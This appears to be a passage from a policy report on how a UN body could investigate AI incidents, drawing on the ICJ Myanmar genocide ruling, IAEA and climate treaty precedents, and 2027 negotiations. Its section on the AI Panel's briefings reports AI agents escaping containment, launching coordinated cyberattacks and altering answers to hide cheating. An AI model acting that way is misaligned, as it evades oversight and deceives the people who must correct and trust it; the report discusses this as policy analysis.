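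Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) recounts that Myanmar's lawyers asked the judges to assess a report by its sources, method, quality and access, and to give it no extra weight merely because it comes from the UN. The access test favored Myanmar, which had kept the investigators out. But the general point was sound, since the judges examine UN fact-finding themselves, as Just Security noted.

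After that examination, the judges ruled on 19 November 2026 that Myanmar had committed genocide, and gave considerable weight to the mechanism's witness statements and six of its analytical reports because of their demanding methodology, according to the case summary in IIMM's *ICJ*. *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (Becker and Trapp, 2026) describes the ruling as the first time the Court has held a state directly responsible for committing genocide.

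The judges voted nine to six on genocide. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment, the dissenters did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious violations, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could also explain the forces' actions. Judges can therefore disagree about intent even when the factual record is strong.

The mechanism's analysis of Facebook had mixed results. The Gambia used it to argue that the military had deliberately spread hatred of the Rohingya, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice examined the "Facebook military network" and considered hate speech as one factor relevant to genocidal intent. But it found, by 14 votes to one, that Myanmar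 had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. An AI investigator could face a similar problem if logs recorded what an agent had done but not what its developer's managers had known or intended.

The International Court of Justice ordered Myanmar to investigate suspects, allow displaced Rohingya to return safely and pay compensation. Myanmar has two years to report on restitution and compensation. It cannot appeal, according to Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports that Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair.

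If Myanmar ignores the judgment, Article 94 of the Charter lets The Gambia turn to the Security Council, where China or Russia could veto any enforcement. The Special Advisory Council's *Navigating the Forthcoming ICJ Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) also recommends resolutions in the Assembly and the Human Rights Council, sanctions, and cases in national courts. None of these requires action by the Security Council. AFP's *Myanmar must break 'cycle of impunity' after genocide ruling* (2026) reported that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged Myanmar to "break the cycle of impunity" at a special session on 7 December.

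### Have the files led to too few trials?

Almost ten years after the Assembly created the Syria mechanism, few senior figures have stood trial in person. Assad fled to Russia, out of reach of the French warrants. In 2024 a Paris court sentenced three of his security chiefs to life in prison in their absence. The defendants who go to prison are usually less powerful, such as Ishaq or Alaa M., a Syrian doctor whom a Frankfurt court convicted of torturing detainees.

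This is a fair description of the results, but the mechanisms have very little control over what causes them. Sitting heads of state, for example, have immunity in other countries' courts. France's highest court annulled an earlier warrant for Assad because he was still president when judges issued it. Koumjian pointed out that Charles Taylor was Liberia's president when prosecutors indicted him, and faced trial only years later. Preserved files let prosecutors act when a leader loses power, which can happen suddenly, as it did with Assad.

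Koumjian also argued that investigations warn potential perpetrators that someone is watching. That claim is hard to test, and the record in Myanmar is discouraging. The military escalated its air attacks before the elections that ended in January 2026, according to IIMM's *Myanmar Mechanism investigations reveal deliberate attacks on civilians by the Myanmar military* (2026).

Waiting would be a much worse strategy for AI. A prosecutor can still use evidence of a murder after twenty years, but a developer may replace a model within months. By the time a court rules on the old model, its successor could have the same flaw and many more users. An AI body should therefore write first for recipients that can act within weeks, and keep the evidence in a form a court could use later.

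### Who could act on a finding about AI?

Five kinds of recipient could use a UN finding under their existing powers, although none of them would have to.

| Recipient | What it could do now | What it would need from the UN |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Request documents, evaluate a model, require changes or impose fines | Facts about a named model and the risk it poses in the EU |
| National regulators and prosecutors | Open or widen an investigation | Leads precise enough to identify which records to demand |
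| Courts hearing liability claims | Consider the finding as evidence | Sources, methods and, ideally, witnesses who can answer questions |
| Insurers | Raise prices, exclude a risk or require safeguards | Comparable figures on how often incidents happen, their causes and their cost |
| Other governments | Stop buying a product or warn the operators of essential services | A short public report and technical signs of the problem |

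The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of the five over general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, the EU's scientific panel can send it a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons for concern. A UN body cannot issue an alert, but it could send its findings to the panel's experts, who could check them and issue one. The office could then evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A finding about a specific version of a model would be far more useful to the panel than a general warning about advanced AI.

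Regulators that can demand records themselves would gain less from a UN finding. The AI Office and several US states were already questioning OpenAI before the AI Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack. A finding would help more in a country whose regulator had never heard of the incident or could not analyse the logs, and it could help regulators in several countries see that they had the same problem.

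Courts would be slower and more demanding. American courts can admit the factual findings of a legally authorised official investigation if the findings are trustworthy, but a company's lawyers would probably dispute whether a UN investigation qualifies. The AI Panel's brief would be weak evidence because it relies on other people's accounts. A stronger file would contain authenticated logs, signed statements, the results of repeated tests and an explanation of why the investigators rejected other possible causes. The UN might also have to waive its staff's immunity so they could testify.

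Companies will be less willing to cooperate if everything they say can be used against them in a lawsuit. American aviation law offers a compromise. Courts hearing damages claims cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the probable cause of an accident, but can use its investigators' factual reports. An AI body could similarly publish the facts separately from its analysis of the causes. But only national law could keep the analysis out of court, so the UN would have to persuade governments to adopt this rule before promising companies that protection.

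Insurers can act without legislation, and some already exclude AI from ordinary liability policies, partly because they have so little data on losses. Several years of consistent records, including near misses, would help them more than one detailed report. Insurers have limited influence over the largest developers, which can afford to cover many of their own losses. Higher premiums might therefore affect the businesses that use AI agents more than the companies that build them.

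Other governments would need the least evidence to act. A health ministry can postpone a purchase because of a credible public report, without proving that anyone broke the law. But some warnings would be too dangerous to publish in full because they would show attackers how to exploit a weakness. At the Security Council in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share information about such threats, according to Xinhua. A UN body could send the technical details through such a channel and publish a shorter account.

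### What the Assembly can do with a finding

The Assembly can debate a finding and recommend measures to states. A useful recommendation would be specific enough for an official to carry out, such as requiring developers to keep an agent's logs for a year. States could ignore it, but those that wanted to act would have a text to copy into their own laws or contracts.

Under Article 96 of the Charter, the Assembly can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on any legal question. The most useful precedent is its request on climate change, which it made by consensus in March 2023. In July 2025 the judges advised that a state can be legally responsible if it fails to regulate private companies' emissions. They treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science. A UN scientific panel's work can therefore carry considerable weight in court, even though the panel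 cannot prescribe anything.

The International Court of Justice might not yet give as much weight to the AI Panel's findings as to the IPCC's, because governments do not approve them as they do the IPCC's summaries, and the Panel's first report is only preliminary. Still, the Assembly could ask the Court what states must do to prevent AI systems developed on their territory from attacking computers in other countries. The judges could start from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the Court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

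The question would have to be general. If the Assembly asked whether the United States was responsible for the Australian database incident, Washington could object that the Assembly was trying to settle a dispute between two states without their consent. The climate opinion took 28 months, which is a long time in AI, so an opinion would be most useful for establishing what governments owe each other, while regulators dealt with particular models.

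If a permanent member vetoed a Security Council text about an AI incident, states could raise the finding in the General Assembly debate that resolution 76/262 requires. A group of states led by Liechtenstein proposed the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus in April 2022. The Assembly's president must hold the debate within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already meeting on the same situation in an emergency special session. The resolution invites the Security Council to submit a report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate, and gives the state that cast the veto priority on the list of speakers.

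This debate needs no request or vote, unlike a Uniting for Peace session, and it does not have to produce a decision. It would force the United States or China to explain a veto in front of the other members. An investigative body could make that more uncomfortable by publishing its evidence before the debate. But sponsors who withdrew their text to avoid a veto would lose this option as well as Uniting for Peace.

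### How governments have received the AI Panel's findings

The AI Panel's co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026, twelve days before their preliminary report came out, so delegates could question them about how they had written it but had no published findings to examine. National statements were limited to three minutes and group statements to five. Co-chair Maria Ressa said the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to UN Transcripts. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, welcomed the Panel's work. The next briefing would be more useful if the Assembly held it a few weeks after a report, once governments had asked their own experts to read it.

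The report then went to the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Panel warned that safeguards were falling behind AI's capabilities and that governments might act too late if they waited for clear evidence. The Global Dialogue's mandate did not require governments to respond to these warnings and left any "common understandings" to later consultations.

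The brief on the Hugging Face attack reached the Security Council much faster. Two days after the Panel published it, co-chair Yoshua Bengio told the Council that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. According to *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, the companies "offer no convincing technical solutions" to the catastrophic risks they acknowledge. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio also called for frontier AI to be licensed.

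The Panel's "non-prescriptive" mandate keeps policy recommendations such as licensing out of its annual reports. Bengio could speak more freely, and the Security Council needed to hear what he thought should be done. But governments opposed to regulation may now find it easier to dismiss the Panel's science as advocacy. At the same meeting, the United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

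Bengio and Altman agreed on one measure, a shared system for reporting AI incidents. Altman also wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. The Assembly could ask the Panel to compare existing definitions of an AI incident, and could then recommend one to states without going through the Security Council. If regulators and insurers adopted that definition, they could count incidents in the same way, and UN findings on different incidents would be much easier to compare.

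## Turning an Assembly body into a treaty agency

An AI body created by the General Assembly could ask to inspect a data centre, but only a treaty or the Security Council could give it the right to do so. No state can veto a treaty, because any group of states can sign one. Some proposals for AI therefore have two stages. The Assembly would first create a weak body, and governments would later negotiate a treaty granting stronger powers.

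History only partly supports this plan. Assembly votes have led to treaties several times, once in under seventeen months. But the resulting powers usually went to a separate organisation rather than to the Assembly's own bodies, and applied only to states that had agreed to them.

### The atomic commission that answered to the Security Council

The Assembly's first resolution, adopted on 24 January 1946, created the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The commission was to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons and limit atomic energy to peaceful uses, with inspections to prevent cheating. Its members were the states on the Security Council plus Canada. It reported to the Security Council, which could also direct it on security matters.

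In June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control the most dangerous nuclear facilities and inspect others, with no veto to protect states that broke the rules. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first and insisted on keeping the veto. The commission backed a version of Baruch's plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's reports.

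The Assembly endorsed the plan anyway that November, but it could not make the Soviet Union accept inspectors. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the Assembly dissolved the commission in January 1952. The sponsors of an AI body should have it report to the Assembly instead. But reporting to the Assembly would not have been enough to save the atomic commission, because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about inspection itself.

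### How the atomic agency got its inspectors

The second attempt began in December 1953, when President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal for an agency that would help countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The Assembly unanimously supported the idea on 4 December 1954 but left governments to write the treaty. Eight countries, led by the United States, produced a first draft. Four more, including the Soviet Union and India, joined them in 1956, and a conference of 81 states approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that October.

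The statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and took effect in July 1957. It let the agency inspect projects that the agency had assisted or that states had chosen to place under its supervision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty created a much wider duty when it took effect in 1970, more than 15 years after the Assembly's vote. It requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

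The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers have no such duty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. The agency succeeded partly because it offered something to everyone who joined. Washington and Moscow wanted to stop other countries from building bombs and did not have to open their own weapons sites, while other members got technical help.

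### Climate science and the climate treaty

Malta asked the Assembly to take up climate change in 1988. The UN's weather and environment organisations set up the IPCC that year, and the Assembly endorsed it in December. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990. On 21 December 1990 the Assembly created a committee to negotiate a treaty in time for the Rio summit of June 1992. The committee adopted the UN climate convention on 9 May 1992, and it took effect in March 1994.

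The negotiators worked quickly partly because they had a deadline and partly because they left out the most difficult obligation. The United States opposed binding limits on emissions, so the convention mainly required members to adopt policies and report on them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for industrialised countries, but the United States never ratified it. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the convention.

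The IPCC gained no new powers and still only reviews research, but the negotiating committee's secretariat went on to serve the convention. If AI oversight follows the same path, the Assembly will have to create a similar committee, because the AI Panel is unlikely to grow into a treaty agency by itself.

### A committee that stayed scientific and a register outside the UN

The Assembly's radiation committee, UNSCEAR, was created in December 1955 and has never acquired regulatory powers. It reports to the Assembly and has stable funding from the regular budget. Other bodies, including the IAEA, use its findings to set safety standards. Velasco and colleagues note that the committee relies on those bodies to act and can be slow to respond to new issues. The AI Panel could remain purely scientific in the same way, but AI has no equivalent of the IAEA to turn the Panel's findings into standards.

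States can create an international body without the country they want to hold responsible, as they did after Russia invaded Ukraine. In November 2022 the Assembly voted 94 to 14, with 73 abstentions, to recommend an international register of the damage caused by the invasion. Six months later, more than 40 states and the European Union set it up through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that had expelled Russia. The register records claims but cannot rule on them. In December 2025 governments opened for signature a treaty to create a commission that would decide the claims. The commission would be created once 25 signatories had ratified the treaty and there was enough funding.

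Russia did not consent to any of this, and did not need to, because the evidence of damage is mostly in Ukraine. But the commission will not be able to make Russia pay. A similar coalition could register harm from AI incidents. Australia, for example, could submit the costs of the intrusion into its health statistics database without waiting for OpenAI or the US government.

| Precedent | What the Assembly did | What added real powers | Who had to consent |
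|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Created it in January 1946 | Nothing | The Soviet Union and the United States above all, and neither accepted the other's terms |
| IAEA | Supported the idea in December 1954 | Its statute in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 | Each member, including at least three of five named countries for the statute |
| Climate | Endorsed the IPCC in 1988 and opened treaty talks in 1990 | The convention in 1994 and the Kyoto Protocol in 2005 | Each state that joined |
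| UNSCEAR | Created it in December 1955 | Nothing | No further consent, as its findings bind nobody |
| Ukraine register | Recommended it in November 2022 | The Council of Europe agreement of May 2023 | The participating states, but not Russia |

One other UN body, the UN Industrial Development Organization, did become a treaty agency. The Assembly created it in 1966, and it became independent in 1985, after at least 80 states had accepted its constitution. The change gave it its own members and budget, but no power to inspect or punish anyone. The United States left at the end of 1996.

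### Whether AI has the same advantages

The IAEA and the climate convention both began with a modest treaty that the leading powers were willing to join. The United States currently does not want even a modest treaty on AI. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected a global framework and presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of American partners, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He wanted governments to treat AI as an opportunity and not mainly as something to restrict. In September the White House's science adviser told the Security Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause, as 尚 and 谭 reported.

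President Trump wants to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that contrasts even with Xi Jinping's, according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026). *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, though it may find the United States' refusal convenient.

The Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, separate from the UN's work. This suggests that Washington may accept limited commitments that it negotiates directly with Beijing. Such a deal need not compete with a wider treaty, since in 1956 the two leading nuclear powers had to agree on a statute before the rest of the world could have a nuclear agency.

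The nuclear precedent also fits poorly because the IAEA's strongest inspection rules apply to countries without the bomb. If an AI treaty exempted the leading powers too, its inspectors would have no right to enter the laboratories that build the most advanced models. The United States and China might want a treaty more once many other countries could build dangerous systems, but by then inspectors would have far more places to check. They would also be looking for software, which, unlike uranium, is easy to copy.

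A narrower subject might attract more support. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested to the Security Council that all countries could agree to ban using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua. The United States and China already belong to the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. But that treaty has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add verification. Governments could easily accept a ban on this use of AI and again refuse the means to check it.

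### What a treaty could do without the leading powers

A treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States could stay out, and even a president who signed would normally need two-thirds of the Senate to support ratification. Member states could still regulate what happens on their own territory, including in data centres that American companies run there. They could also bar companies from selling advanced models in their markets unless the developer accepted inspections in its home country.

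The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, similarly gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with those outside the treaty. The same tactic would be riskier for AI, because businesses in the member countries could lose access to the best models and the United States might retaliate. The tactic would probably work only if several large markets acted together, so that a developer had more to lose by staying out.

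The rule for when the treaty takes effect would also need care. The Paris Agreement on climate required ratification by 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions. If an AI treaty set the same threshold for computing power, the United States alone could keep it from ever taking effect, because it has three-quarters of the leading AI supercomputing power.

Requiring ratification by both the United States and China would create the same problem, and would give China a veto as well. Requiring ratification by any 30 or 40 states would avoid this. The treaty would then start without most of the leading laboratories, but its members could set up an inspectorate, train its staff on the data centres they control, and let other states join later.

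### Proposals that begin in the Assembly

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI discussed an agency in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) but did not recommend one. It said governments might need one if the risks became more serious. It recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, which became the AI Panel and the Global Dialogue.

Others wanted to go further. In September 2024 the Millennium Project, a futures research group, and two partners sent the Assembly's president an open letter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people across a broad range of tasks. The letter, which had 230 signatories, proposed an Assembly resolution, followed by a convention and then a specialised agency (Mindplex, *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*, 2024).

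The most developed version of this plan appeared on 28 May 2025 in a report for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly. The council is a group of former Assembly presidents, founded in 1992 (dw2, *Governance of the transition to AGI*, 2025). It cannot commit the UN to anything, although the Indian broadcaster NDTV presented the report as a UN warning in *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*. Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, chaired the expert panel that wrote the report. The panel also included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue (The Millennium Project, *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations*, 2025).

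Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a presentation to the council, listed the report's five recommendations:

- a special session of the Assembly on AGI;
- a global observatory to track research and warn governments early;
- a system to certify that AGI is secure and trustworthy;
- a UN framework convention with shared objectives and flexible protocols;
- a feasibility study for a UN agency on AGI.

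The special session would be the easiest to arrange. Under Article 20 of the Charter, a majority of UN members (97 states) can request one, and no permanent member can block it. A special session has no extra powers, but it can get governments to focus on a subject. The one on HIV/AIDS in 2001 backed a global health fund, which governments and donors launched outside the UN the next year.

The Assembly could also create the observatory by resolution. Governments dropped early warnings from the AI Panel's proposed tasks in 2025, so they would probably resist giving that task to a new body. The observatory would need information that companies have not published, because if it relied on public research, it would largely duplicate the AI Panel.

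Still, Glenn's presentation gave a reason for having one. According to the presentation, Bengio said that the Panel had no working group on AGI and that most members worried more about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power. He described resistance to more hypothetical risks from ordinary academics as well as members with industry ties. The Panel has since published a brief on losing control of AI agents, so this complaint from May is partly out of date. But 40 people with such different priorities will not always give early warnings much space.

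Certification is harder. The Assembly could endorse a voluntary standard, but certifiers would need to test unreleased models and examine how developers protect them. Developers might agree to this if governments and insurers preferred certified products. However, a false assurance could be worse than none, and nobody yet has a reliable test showing that an advanced model will never deceive its users or escape control.

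The convention and the agency would need a treaty, so the report sensibly called for a study of the agency first. The study could compare costs, powers and inspection methods without committing any government. The report also acknowledged that managing AGI would be much more complex than managing nuclear systems.

Progress has been slow. *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025) reports that the panel submitted its report to the Assembly's president and that diplomats discussed it at a dinner for the next president, Annalena Baerbock. A year after publication, Glenn's list of points "for discussion" still included finding member states to request the special session and drafting a resolution for the feasibility study. It also included a draft treaty that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, was preparing. These remain experts' proposals without a government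 willing to do for them what Malta did for climate change.

### The case for a smaller UN role

Ryan Nabil, of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation in Washington, made the opposing case to the UN in February 2025. In *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role in AI* (Nabil, 2025), he argued that the UN lacks the legal means and enforcement capacity to impose AI rules, and that many decisions are best left to governments that know their own economies and political systems. He said overreaching would damage the UN's credibility and distract it from useful work. He wanted existing UN agencies to deal with AI in their own fields, with a small office to coordinate them.

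Nabil was right about the UN's current powers, but the UN had no power to inspect nuclear sites in 1954 either. The IAEA's authority came from treaties its members later accepted. His objection is much stronger against a single agency with a vague mandate to regulate all AI. An agency that investigated incidents, or verified one specific ban, would leave most decisions to governments.

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that only networks of cooperating institutions can keep up with AI, and that governments should not consolidate its governance. The precedents partly support this, since even the fast climate talks took longer than AI companies now take between major models. National AI institutes, by contrast, can agree on a new test in weeks.

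But networks tend to include the countries that already have expertise. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that have taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance. Those countries could suffer an AI incident too, and some of them host data centres. A network could develop the inspection methods while the Assembly worked on a treaty that would let more countries use them.

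Governments could also start elsewhere. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization since 2025.

### What could happen in 2027

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea will chair it, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. South Korea's president has compared AI with the nuclear threat that faced the UN at its founding, as the Stimson Center noted. His ambassador still may not push for an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, because the co-chairs need to keep every government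 involved.

The first Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries but produced little that a treaty could build on. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs found agreement on AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the need for cooperation, and that they described the UN as a "convening platform". In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed six results that were more concrete for the first two Dialogues, including a framework for evaluating advanced AI and a paper on institutional options, both of which would still be useful in 2027.

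The next co-chairs have a harder job, because they must also lead the consultations on "common understandings". The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that governments still disagree about the scope, priorities and "institutional forms" of AI governance. The Dialogue's broad participation makes it legitimate but also makes agreement harder, according to the Center's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

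The results will inform the review of the Global Digital Compact, due in September 2027, where the Assembly could strengthen the AI Panel, restrict it or end it. The UN resolution says the common understandings are for "further discussions", so they could later be a starting point for treaty talks even if the review produces nothing.

| Step | Authority | Funding | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue, May 2027 | A summary recording which governments' ideas have wide support | Public pledges to a common fund | Promises by developers to keep logs and admit investigators |
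| Co-chairs' consultations, before the review | A shared definition of an AI incident | Agreement that the Panel needs stable money | Agreement that regulators should share evidence with the UN |
| Review, from September 2027 | A wider mandate, a new incident body or a treaty committee | Regular budget posts from 2028 | A request to states and companies to cooperate |
| A later treaty | Duties for the states that join | Compulsory contributions from members | Inspection as of right on members' territory |

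A single government can weaken the result most during the consultations, because their purpose is to reach agreement. The co-chairs write the summary of the Dialogue themselves, so it is safer. They could use it to record broad support for an incident body even if the United States refused to include one in the common understandings.

Sponsors also do not have to settle for what can be agreed in the review. An ordinary Assembly resolution, passed by a majority, can change the Panel's mandate, create a separate incident body or open treaty talks. Opponents would also need a majority to abolish the Panel, and only two states voted against appointing its members in February 2026. The more likely danger is that the review renews everything but again leaves the costs to existing resources and donors. Requests for regular budget money for 2028 should be ready by the autumn, before the Fifth Committee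 settles the budget in December.

António Guterres will have left office by then. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of his successor critical for the UN's work on AI. The next Secretary-General will oversee the Panel's secretariat and, unless the Assembly changes the rules, recommend its next 40 members. He or she could also offer to carry out the agency study, which would give sponsors a modest request to make at the review.

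If the Assembly created a treaty committee in December 2027 and it worked as fast as the climate negotiators, it would finish in May 2029. If it took as long as the IAEA's statute did, it would finish that autumn. Both dates fall after the next US president takes office in January 2029, so sponsors could begin without the current administration's support. They would still need an incident body in the meantime, because negotiators will write better inspection rules if they know how earlier incidents happened and which records were missing.
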